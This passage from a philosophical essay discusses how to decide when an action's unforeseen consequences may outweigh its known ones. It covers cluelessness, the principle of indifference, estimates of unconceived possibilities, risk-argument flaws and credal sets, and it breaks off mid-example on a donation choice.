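James Lenman had objected to this reasoning in 2000, in a critique of consequentialism, the view that the goodness of an act's consequences determines whether it is right. As Greaves reports his objection, the reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which is false. This principle requires giving several possibilities equal probabilities when there is evidential symmetry between them, that is, when the evidence gives no more reason to believe one than another. Greaves agrees that the argument needs some such principle. Without one, a person could give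 a probability of 0.9 to the story in which helping leads to the dictator, admit that she had no reason for it, and still be doing nothing wrong.

The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the cases. In Greaves's example, somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The probability that the book is red is a half if the cases are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the cases are ten different colours. Measured quantities cause the same problem. Suppose a 100-kilometre journey takes between one and two hours, so the average speed is between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour. Spreading probability evenly over the times gives a 1 in 2 chance that the journey takes less than an hour and a half, but spreading it evenly over the speeds gives a 2 in 3 chance.

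The choice of cases can change a decision. Suppose the moth comes out ahead by 10 in the conservationist's table, and its unlisted effects on wildlife are worth either +30 or −30. If she treats "wildlife gains" and "wildlife loses" as equally likely, R averages zero and she releases the moth. If she divides the losses into harm to native plants, harm to birds and harm to other insects, and gives all four cases a probability of a quarter, R averages 7.5 − 22.5 = −15. The total is then −5, so she uproots the cactus by hand. A colleague who divided the gains into three and left the losses whole would get an average of +15 for R.

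Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason. Greaves thinks they have gone too far, because the problem refutes only a version that applies to every way of dividing up the possibilities. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of a half. She also points to medical trials, where statisticians often start from a "flat" prior, which favours no answer before the data come in. She says that a person who rejected all reasoning from indifference would have no grounds for accepting a doctor's figure for the chance that he is ill. This example is weaker than the coin, since doctors can often start from how common a disease is. A Bayesian would reply, however, that interpreting those frequencies also requires a prior.

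Greaves's strongest point is that the paired stories divide in the same way. If we divide the story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator into ten versions, the story in which walking on leads to one divides into the same ten. The probabilities match at every level of detail, so it doesn't matter how we divide the stories. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the restricted principle in general and that she relies on being able to recognise a good case, which seems to be enough for the old lady example.

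The moth case is different because releasing an insect into a landscape where it has never lived has different kinds of side effects from pulling up plants by hand. The moth could become a pest, and there is no equally plausible way for uprooting cactus to create one.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. She contrasts them with complex cluelessness, which has three conditions:

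- there are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one option would tend to be substantially better than those of the other;
- there are also some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example of the simple kind is moving a hand to the left. This might disturb the air and eventually cause a hurricane in Bangladesh, which leads to an uprising and then to democratic reforms. Keeping the hand still might just as easily set off the same events.

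Greaves's example of the complex kind is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. The standard estimate of its benefit counts the deaths prevented among children under five but leaves out the effects on population. A child who survives adds one person for perhaps 60 years and may later have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children are born nearby, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If the population grows, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Greaves also mentions the political worry that health services funded from abroad may make governments less inclined to provide their own. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the child, and she thinks we can neither dismiss the possibility that they are harmful overall nor be confident that they are.

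Greaves argues that this case is not symmetric, even though there are reasons on both sides. The arguments that the world has too many people are not mirror images of the arguments that it has too few. No plausible principle requires a person to give a claim a probability of a half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. Even if one did, R would not have to average zero, because its possible positive and negative values could differ in size. For example, an equal chance of +20 and −60 averages −20.

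One decision can involve both kinds of unknown effect. Whichever option the conservationist chooses, her travels will change which strangers meet, and she can set those effects to zero. She can't treat her worry about pests the same way. Other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly, which is evidence about R even if she can't say how much it should count against the moth.

Suppose that she can say only that the mean of R lies between −15 and 15, the two figures that the different divisions produced. With M = 10, the expected value of D is then between −5 and 25. The range for R includes the break-even value of −10, so the calculation no longer settles the choice. Five-sixths of the range favours the moth, but to treat that as a probability of five-sixths, she would have to spread her belief evenly over the range. That would be applying the principle of indifference again, this time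 to a case with no natural division.

The odds change only slightly. With a standard deviation of 100, the moth has a 54 per cent chance of being the better option if the mean of R is zero, and a chance of between 48 and 60 per cent if the mean can be anywhere in the range. When most of what matters is unknown, a little uncertainty about the mean can reverse a choice.

Greaves is more tentative about all this than about simple cluelessness. She allows that a sceptic may be right to say that a rational person just settles on some probabilities, after which the expected values follow as usual. The alternative she explores is to represent the person's belief by a whole set of probability functions. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines such deep uncertainty with a permissive rule for choosing, and argues that many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend are then hard to justify.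 (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of using money and time that do the most good.)

### What a new discovery does to the balance

In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a series of essays that extends the worry to nearly everything an impartial altruist might do. An impartial altruist, in his sense, wants whatever is best for everyone affected, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni concludes that because such a person has thought of most of the relevant consequences only coarsely or not at all, she has no impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. He adds that she can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

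Part of his case is against an assumption he calls Symmetry, that the catch-all contributes the same expected value to every option. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, objects that discovering a new consideration breaks the balance, because it should change what one believes about the considerations still to be found. Suppose the conservationist realises that the moth could become a pest. She could draw two conclusions, which are not mirror images of each other. Perhaps introduced animals cause trouble in more ways than she had imagined, so she should expect more bad news. Or perhaps she has now found the main danger, and what remains is mostly harmless.

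Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, called this "great news". He argued that if discoveries show which way our estimates are wrong, we should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions, and that not knowing how to combine them is different from learning nothing.

The objection is weak as an argument about future discoveries. A coin about to be tossed has a one-half probability of landing heads, although in a few seconds that probability will be one or zero. Similarly, if the conservationist expects tomorrow's news to move her estimate of R to either +20 or −20, and the two are equally likely, her estimate today should be zero. Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes as a defender of cancelling, makes this point about "black swans", meaning surprises nobody has pictured. If he has no reason to think they will make an event more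 or less likely, he keeps his probability the same but expects it to vary more in future.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns discoveries people have already made. Anyone who has thought about a large question for years has seen several new considerations turn up, some of which reversed earlier conclusions. Those discoveries are evidence about what else is missing, so people do have some evidence about R. On this reading, DiGiovanni is saying that the altruist's situation is more like the bed nets case than the moving hand case.

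DiGiovanni also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who says that he is happy to let the chance of doing harm through "weird butterfly effects" cancel against the chance of doing extra good. MacAskill is talking about changes in who gets born over the coming thousands of years. Greaves regards those effects as simple, so the quotation doesn't really conflict with Greaves's view.

A commenter called Arepo defends zero more directly in the discussion under *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), the notice for an essay competition about DiGiovanni's argument. Arepo says that people should update on whatever they become aware of and keep treating "genuine unknowns" as having an expected value of zero. This works for whatever remains once a person has used all her evidence, but the dispute is over how much remains. If past discoveries are even slightly informative about what is still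 missing, part of R is not a genuine unknown and needs an estimate.

### Are the listed effects a fair sample?

One can also defend choosing by M without assuming that R averages zero. In the argument DiGiovanni calls Extrapolation, the known considerations are a sample of all considerations, so an option that does well on the known ones will probably do well on the rest.

If the sample were fair, this would be a stronger argument than cancelling. Suppose an analyst has listed 20 effects out of 200, and they favour A by 0.5 each on average, so M = 10. A fair sample suggests that the other 180 effects also favour A by about 0.5 each on average. R would then be about 90 and D about 100, whereas D would be only 10 if the other effects cancelled out.

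DiGiovanni objects that the sample isn't fair. For example, people are more likely to think of a possibility if they find it interesting, and interesting possibilities may not favour the same option as dull ones. The unlisted effects would only have to favour the other option slightly to change the result. In the example, B is better if the 180 unlisted effects favour it by more than about 0.056 each, even though the listed ones favour A by 0.5 each.

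Sometimes the direction of the bias is obvious, and an analyst can correct for it. When the EPA put dollar figures on the costs of its turbine rule and left the health benefits blank, readers could tell that the estimated net benefit was too low. A project's sponsors, who have spent months on its benefits, have probably missed more of its costs than its benefits.

DiGiovanni is concerned with cases in which we don't know the direction of a bias. People then tend to say that the bias is as likely to favour one option as the other, so it averages out. He thinks this repeats the mistake in Symmetry, because it replaces "we don't know which way we are biased" with the much stronger claim that we are exactly unbiased on average.

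He is right that the stronger claim doesn't follow, but choosing by M only requires the average of R to be above −M. If the conservationist's M were 40, any average between −15 and 15 would still favour the moth, and she could ignore whether the unknown effects balance exactly. DiGiovanni accepts this for ordinary decisions. He thinks beliefs about everyday matters are also imprecise, but usually not enough to change what one should do. He and his critics disagree about how wide the range of averages is for decisions with effects across the whole future, and neither side has a way of measuring it.

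### Defences of the best guess

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), by the forum user tobycrisford, was one of 76 essays the competition drew that summer. It tries to justify ignoring most unknown effects. The essay considers the difference in value between two options picked at random from a randomly chosen decision. The distribution of this difference must be symmetric around zero, since the order of the options is arbitrary. The essay then assumes that the spread is small, about the range of welfare that one individual might experience, and that the same goes for each separate part of an action's effects.

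How much a speculative estimate should be discounted depends on the spread of the prior distribution. Suppose the prior is normal and centered on zero, and a speculative argument puts a distant effect at 1,000, with a normally distributed error whose standard error is 1,000. Bayes's rule reduces that estimate to 0.1 if the prior has a standard deviation of 10, but only to 500 if the standard deviation is 1,000. A well-measured effect of 10, with a standard error of 2, hardly changes in either case. With the narrower prior, a donor could count the malaria deaths that nets prevent and neglect speculation about the far future.

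The narrow spread is an implausible description of the world, because the old lady's crossing alone seems to change far more than one person's welfare. The essay calls its starting distribution "biased" and defends it on pragmatic grounds, as a choice a consequentialist is free to make. The symmetry is also of limited use, because it holds for two options picked blindly, whereas the conservationist knows which of her options involves releasing an insect.

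Other critics defend best guesses without claiming that unknown effects cancel out. Soares argues that a person who has to act must settle on some probability, even if doing so is uncomfortable. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose is not a reason to think one option is better. Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points out that people predict difficult geopolitical events better than chance, and thinks similar reasoning about which actions do more good should also be better than nothing.

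If Lewis is right, guessing slightly better than chance is enough to gain on average. Suppose the better option is always better by 80. Someone whose guesses are right 51 per cent of the time gains 0.51 × 80 − 0.49 × 80 = 1.6 on average, while a coin toss gains nothing. Someone who is right 49 per cent of the time loses 1.6. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked such guesses against the distant future, and that intuition about it may be systematically biased. In that case, a success rate just below 50 per cent is as hard to rule out as one just above it.

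Jim Buhler's entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), is a short story about where best guesses stop being good enough. Each station on the train's route is a decision that is harder to judge than the one before. One premise of the story is that extinction is bad. The first decision is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. The next is whether to stop a hostile superintelligent AI from attempting the same thing. This is nearly as clear, although a humanity that survived the attempt might be more careful afterwards. A much later decision is whether to try to persuade the American government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously, since trying could instead make the government more suspicious of Russia and readier to retaliate.

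The button has no R, because the story specifies the whole outcome. A commenter made a similar objection, that the example works only because it states the long-term consequences in advance. At later stations, the range for R widens while M shrinks, and at some point the range includes −M. Buhler's well-informed passenger thinks this happens before the train reaches any decision a real person faces, but she can't say exactly where.

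In *Results* (2026), Will Aldred reports that the competition's judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, and that the entries had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that DiGiovanni is right, because he was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had worked with him on related questions. The winners' approach is stronger evidence. In the essays the judges discussed, the winners looked for ways to choose when the expected values remain indeterminate, and did not rely on cancelling.

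## How much probability to give to what nobody has thought of

An analyst who can't assume that unlisted outcomes cancel out can try to estimate them, starting with c, the probability of the catch-all. A small error in c can change the decision, and the usual ways of estimating a probability work badly for an outcome nobody has described.

### A hypothesis with no content

Bayes's rule updates the probability of a hypothesis using its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, pointed out in *Scientific Inference* (1970) that the catch-all has no definite likelihood. We can work out how probable the result of a feeding trial would be if the moth ate only cactus, but not how probable it would be if the truth were something we haven't thought of.

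Suppose an engineer gives the listed causes of a fault a total probability of 95 per cent and unlisted causes 5 per cent. She then gets a meter reading that had a 20 per cent probability if the cause is on her list. If the reading had a 1 per cent probability under an unlisted cause, the probability of an unlisted cause falls to about 0.3 per cent. If an unlisted cause made the reading certain, that probability rises to about 21 per cent. She can't tell which figure to use, because "some other cause" is too vague a description to settle how probable the reading was.

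She can avoid the problem by comparing the listed causes only with each other, because the catch-all's likelihood cancels out of their ratio. She can then decide which known cause is most likely, but not whether to shut down the machine, because that decision depends on c.

Another response is to put in a number and see how much depends on it. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for a theory in particle physics on which every known kind of particle has a partner. It compares an optimist and a pessimist about the theory who differ only in the prior probability they give to other explanations of the evidence, including explanations nobody has conceived. For several pieces of evidence, physicists know of no rival explanation, so the prior covers only unconceived ones. Its default value is the probability that a new hypothesis with no support would be viable.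 Using an explicit number at least makes the disagreement visible, since two people can agree about every known explanation and still reach different conclusions because one is more confident that no explanation is missing.

### Counting earlier surprises

When similar events recur, past surprises are evidence about c. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a chemical plant has logged 100 incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is 0.12.

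To see why, take one incident out of the log and ask whether the other 99 include anything like it. For 12 of the 100 incidents, they don't. More exactly, let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n independent incidents is the sum over all kinds of

n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that an incident is of a kind not seen in n − 1 others. The safety officer doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or what the unseen ones are like.

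She needs the incidents to be independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities. If the plant switches to a new process, the old log may be little help in predicting the next surprise. The conservationist's problem is even harder, because her record is of uprooting cactus, not releasing moths. A register of other imported pest controls would be more relevant, but she would have to judge whether they were similar enough to the moth.

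The estimate also depends on how finely the log is sorted. If the officer records valve failures by day and by night as different kinds, more incidents will be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will rise. The count of 12 is also subject to chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 if it behaves like most counts of rare events. The 0.12 is the probability that the next incident will be new, and doesn't measure how much damage it will do.

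Economists have connected such estimates to the theory of rational choice. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a family of rules in which the probability that the next observation is new is

(αk + θ) / (n + θ),

where n is the number of observations so far and k is the number of distinct kinds among them. A higher θ means more initial openness to novelty, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly past novelties raise the expectation of more. The table applies three such rules to the plant's log on the assumption that its 100 incidents fall into 30 kinds. The parameter values are illustrative except where the rule fixes them.

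| Rule | α | θ | Probability that the next incident is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan (1838) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ewens (1972) | 0 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Two-parameter rule | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 |

If the same 100 incidents had fallen into 60 kinds, the first two rules would give the same answers as before, and the third would give 0.31. Only the third rule uses the number of kinds discovered, so it fits the best version of DiGiovanni's objection, that past discoveries are evidence about what is still missing.

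Schipper proves that a person follows these rules exactly when her preferences among bets meet certain conditions, so an observer could in principle work out her α and θ from her bets. The conditions include a kind of symmetry over time. After the first observation, for instance, seeing the same kind again and then a new kind must be as likely as seeing a new kind and then the first kind again. This symmetry might suit a funding agency that picks projects in the same way every year, but it would not suit a field in which one discovery sets off a burst of others. The conditions also don't determine which α and θ a person ought to have, and in the table that choice changes the answer by a factor of 16.

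### Making room for a new possibility

When somebody does think of a new possibility, its probability has to come from somewhere. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build on a rule they had proposed a year earlier, called reverse Bayesianism. It keeps the ratios between the old possibilities the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the probability before the discovery, and P⁺ is the probability after it. Suppose the tenant gave a rent rise 0.6 and no rise 0.4. She then realises that the landlord might sell, and gives that 0.1. The other two share the remaining 0.9 in the old proportion, so they fall to 0.54 and 0.36. The rule does not produce the 0.1, which she has to judge for herself.

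Holding the ratios fixed seems sensible if the new possibility has no bearing on which of the old ones is true. Steele and Stefánsson give several examples in which it does have a bearing:

- Nineteenth-century physicists had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Hearing of special relativity, which none of them had conceived, changed the relative probability of the two answers.
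- A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. Someone suggests that they may be planning his surprise party. An affair now seems less likely compared with their being warm friends.
- A filmgoer with poor French and German wonders whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or hard. She expects the cinema's simple-minded owner to choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely.

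They take an even simpler example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair British ten-pence coin tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Heads, tails and lion each have a probability of a half. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally probable, since the coin is fair. But the rule also requires heads and lion to stay equally probable, which leaves Stonehenge with a probability of zero.

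A defender might say that each example has two steps, becoming aware of a possibility and then learning something from it, and that only the second changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc, because nothing separate happens at the second step. The coin example supports them, since just adding Stonehenge to the possibilities changes one of the ratios.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a weaker rule for when the ratios should hold. A patient gives three diseases, A, B and C, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, which he had never heard of, and that tests have ruled out the second. If he divides C's probability evenly between the variants, he removes 1/8 from C and divides each remaining probability by 7/8, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news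 doesn't rule out any part of either.

The patient chooses the even division himself, though. If he thinks nearly all cases of C are of the second variant, A rises to almost 2/3, and if he thinks hardly any are, it stays near 1/2. When every possibility he had considered lies partly inside the news and partly outside it, Piermont's rule requires only that probabilities of zero stay zero. Karni and Vierø quote the statistician Sandy Zabell on the same difficulty: "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with." The discoveries that would matter most to a calculation are often of this kind.

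### A value for "none of the above"

In the original form of reverse Bayesianism, each discovery comes as a complete surprise, and the person then acts as if her new list of possibilities were complete. In their later model, Karni and Vierø let her expect more discoveries. They add a consequence called "none of the above" and show that, if her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she had given it both a probability and a utility. The utility is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her.

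Their example is a choice between an established drug with a long record and a new one that may have unforeseen side effects. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds half the time and has no chance of an unforeseen outcome, so its expected value is 5. The new drug has a 0.6 probability of success, 0.3 of failure, and 0.1 of an unforeseen outcome. Its expected value is 6 + 0.1u, where u is the utility of the unforeseen outcome, so it is the better choice if u is above −10.

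Now suppose doctors discover one of the unforeseen effects, a rash worth −5, and give it a probability of 0.06. The patient could respond to this discovery in different ways.

| What happens to the unknown | Success | Failure | Rash | Still unknown | New drug is better if u is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.10 | −10 |
| It shrinks | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −17.5 |
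| It stays the same | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −3 |
| It grows | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

Success is about twice as likely as failure in every row, so reverse Bayesianism permits all of these reactions. In the second row, the rash makes the patient more willing to take the new drug. In the last, she takes it only if she expects the remaining surprises to be pleasant. Karni and Vierø think a discovery can reasonably either lower or raise the probability of further surprises. Exploring a region of the Earth leaves less to explore, but discovering the structure of DNA suggested that there was more to learn than biologists had thought.

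In their model, a person's choices can reveal that she is allowing for the unknown. If a patient bets that the new drug is more likely to succeed but still takes the old one, she must be considering some outcome other than success or failure.

One could try to base u on known outcomes. In *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, Bordley (1993) suggests giving similar utilities to similar events, including unforeseen ones. This works only to the extent that unforeseen events resemble the listed ones. Rescaling relies on much the same assumption.

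A single u for every option is also too restrictive. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, lets the utility of the unknown differ between acts, and between circumstances for the same act. Someone might expect good surprises from using artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. In simplified form, the score of an act a becomes

(expected utility of a's known consequences) + qₐ × uₐ,

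where qₐ is the probability that a has an unknown consequence and uₐ is how good or bad the person expects it to be.

Vierø illustrates this with two COVID-19 vaccines that have the same scientific description. Suppose the known effects of each are worth 6, each has a 0.1 probability of an unknown effect, and going without a vaccine is worth 5.5. A person who thinks an unknown effect would add 5 to the first vaccine's value but subtract 10 from the second's values them at 6.5 and 5. She prefers the first vaccine to none, and none to the second. An observer who doesn't distinguish between the two vaccines will think that she contradicts herself.

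Setting a separate uₐ for each act allows for real differences between options. The record of imported pest controls, for example, gives the conservationist some reason to set a lower uₐ for releasing the moth than for uprooting cactus. But with that freedom, almost any choice between unfamiliar options can be made to look consistent. These models describe what a coherent person's choices imply about her attitude to the unknown, but she can't use them to judge whether that attitude is sensible.

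### When the calculation itself may be wrong

R also includes errors in the terms already on the list. These errors matter most when a calculated probability is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, the full probability is

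P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if so, the catastrophe has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, so the total is about 100 times the report's figure. In Ord and colleagues' example, both chances are one in a thousand and the total is just over one in a million.

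One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The reply is that when a calculated probability is almost zero, almost any other figure is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the estimate. For an event that a report calls almost certain, allowing for a flaw lowers the estimate, and for probabilities near the middle of the scale it makes little difference.

Researchers can collect evidence about the chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine. Ord and colleagues recommend looking separately at the background theory,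 the model and the arithmetic. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error.

The other number, the risk if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the paper calculates how low this risk would have to be to keep expected deaths below 1,000. If the LHC destroyed the Earth, it would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the total probability must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must therefore be below 0.15 per cent. The paper calls it "overly bold" to assume so low a figure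 without a further argument.

That seems too pessimistic, because a flaw in a safety argument is not itself evidence of danger. The paper's own history of the Brookhaven case suggests this. Part of the argument for safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

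Still, the formula shows which figures deserve attention. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The paper objects that the chance that such a figure is wrong is far larger than the figure itself. Replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻⁵⁰ would make no practical difference to P(X), but a second, independent argument could reduce it a great deal.

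Mangano and Steven Giddings had offered three arguments in 2008. Black holes made in the collider should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If both claims were wrong, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, adding more arguments that depend on it can't bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 in 1,000.

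Some critics say this reasoning would forbid everything, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is another case of Greaves's simple cluelessness. The LHC is different because people had proposed specific ways that running it could cause disaster, but none for leaving it switched off.

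### What people leave out of "all other problems"

Experiments suggest that people who estimate c by intuition set it too low. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch accounted for. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other participants saw versions with three of the named branches missing. If these participants had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing causes' share to the last branch.

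| Branches missing from the diagram | "All other problems", per 100 failures | Figure that would match the full diagram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7 | 61.1 |

People raised their estimates when the list was shorter, but by far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar effect among hospitality managers judging why restaurants fail.

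The original explanation was that people don't think of causes they can't see on the page. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988) that participants may instead file a missing cause under a branch that remains. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor might count it as a battery problem, in which case they haven't neglected it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people lean towards giving every category on a list an equal share. That tendency can't fully explain the results here. Each shortened diagram had four branches, so an equal share would be 25, and a pull from 46.8 or 61.1 towards 25 would not produce answers below 25.

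The right-hand figures are roughly three times the middle ones, but that doesn't justify tripling one's estimate of the catch-all. The ratio depends on which branches the experimenters removed, and the right-hand figures are another group's opinions, not the true causes of breakdowns. Every missing cause was one that most drivers have heard of, so the experiment shows that people neglect familiar causes when a list omits them, but it can't measure how they treat causes that nobody has thought of.

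### Calculated and observed failures

Engineers call the same problem completeness uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on risk assessment distinguishes sources of risk that analysts know they have left out from those that nobody has identified. Analysts can often bound the first kind. The obvious check for the second is to compare calculated failure rates with observed ones.

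In his appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about 39 per cent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

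This refutes the managers' figure, but it isn't good evidence about causes nobody had imagined. *Challenger* broke up because a rubber seal failed in a booster rocket, and *Columbia* because insulating foam had damaged its wing. Engineers had seen damaged seals and falling foam on earlier flights. The managers' main mistake was giving known dangers too little probability, and listing more dangers would not have fixed that.

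Nuclear power has a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of such accidents at that rate was about 0.7. There had been at least three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the rate was right, the probability of three or more was about 4 per cent. However, the study had examined two American plants, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design. Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the record look worse. The comparison suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it does not show how much of the error came from causes the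 study had missed.

A clearer case of a missing term is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which Ord and colleagues describe. In 1954, its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, about twice the top of that range. The designers had excellent theory and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

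Rare disasters may never happen often enough to test a calculation directly, so Ord and colleagues suggest testing it on smaller, more common failures. Suppose a model of the chemical plant predicts 10 minor leaks a year, and the log records 14, of which 4 had causes that the model doesn't include. Then about 29 per cent of leaks have causes outside the model, which is a usable estimate of c for leaks. Using that estimate for explosions assumes that the model misses the same share of their causes, and the plant may have had no explosions to check this against.

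## Keeping the value as a range, and setting aside what the range cannot settle

When nobody can defend a single figure for an unknown term, an analyst can carry several figures through the calculation and see whether they lead to the same choice. The conservationist did this when she could say only that the mean of R lay between −15 and 15. Some philosophers think a range like this most accurately describes what a person believes. They then need a rule for choosing when the range doesn't show which option is better.

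### Beliefs without a single number

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent a person's beliefs. Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a drought is between 0.2 and 0.5, and her evidence doesn't let her narrow it further. For each number in that range, her credal set contains a function that gives drought that probability. She isn't claiming that one of these numbers is correct and that she has yet to find out which.

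Each function in the set gives each option its own expected value. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, compare options by checking whether the functions agree:

- A is better than B if its expected value is at least as high under every function, and higher under at least one.
- A and B are equally good if their expected values are the same under every function.
- In all other cases the comparison is indeterminate, which means that neither option is better and they are not equally good either.

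Two options can have wide, overlapping ranges and still be easy to compare. Suppose A is worth x + 5 and B is worth x, and the average of x could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Each option's range covers 2,000 points, but A is ahead by 5 whatever the average of x is. The comparison depends on the range of the difference, M + R, not the range of each option's total.

The usual rule for choosing with a credal set is maximality. It allows a person to choose any option unless another available option is better according to every probability function in the set. If some functions favour A and others favour B, she may choose either.

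### The donation case

Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Mogensen's main example. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. AMF does far more immediate good, but the effect on population that Greaves describes could speed up technological progress or use up resources. The three beneficiaries are a child whom the bed nets would save, a child who would get a wish, and future generations.

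| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3. Her gift then has an expected value of

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.
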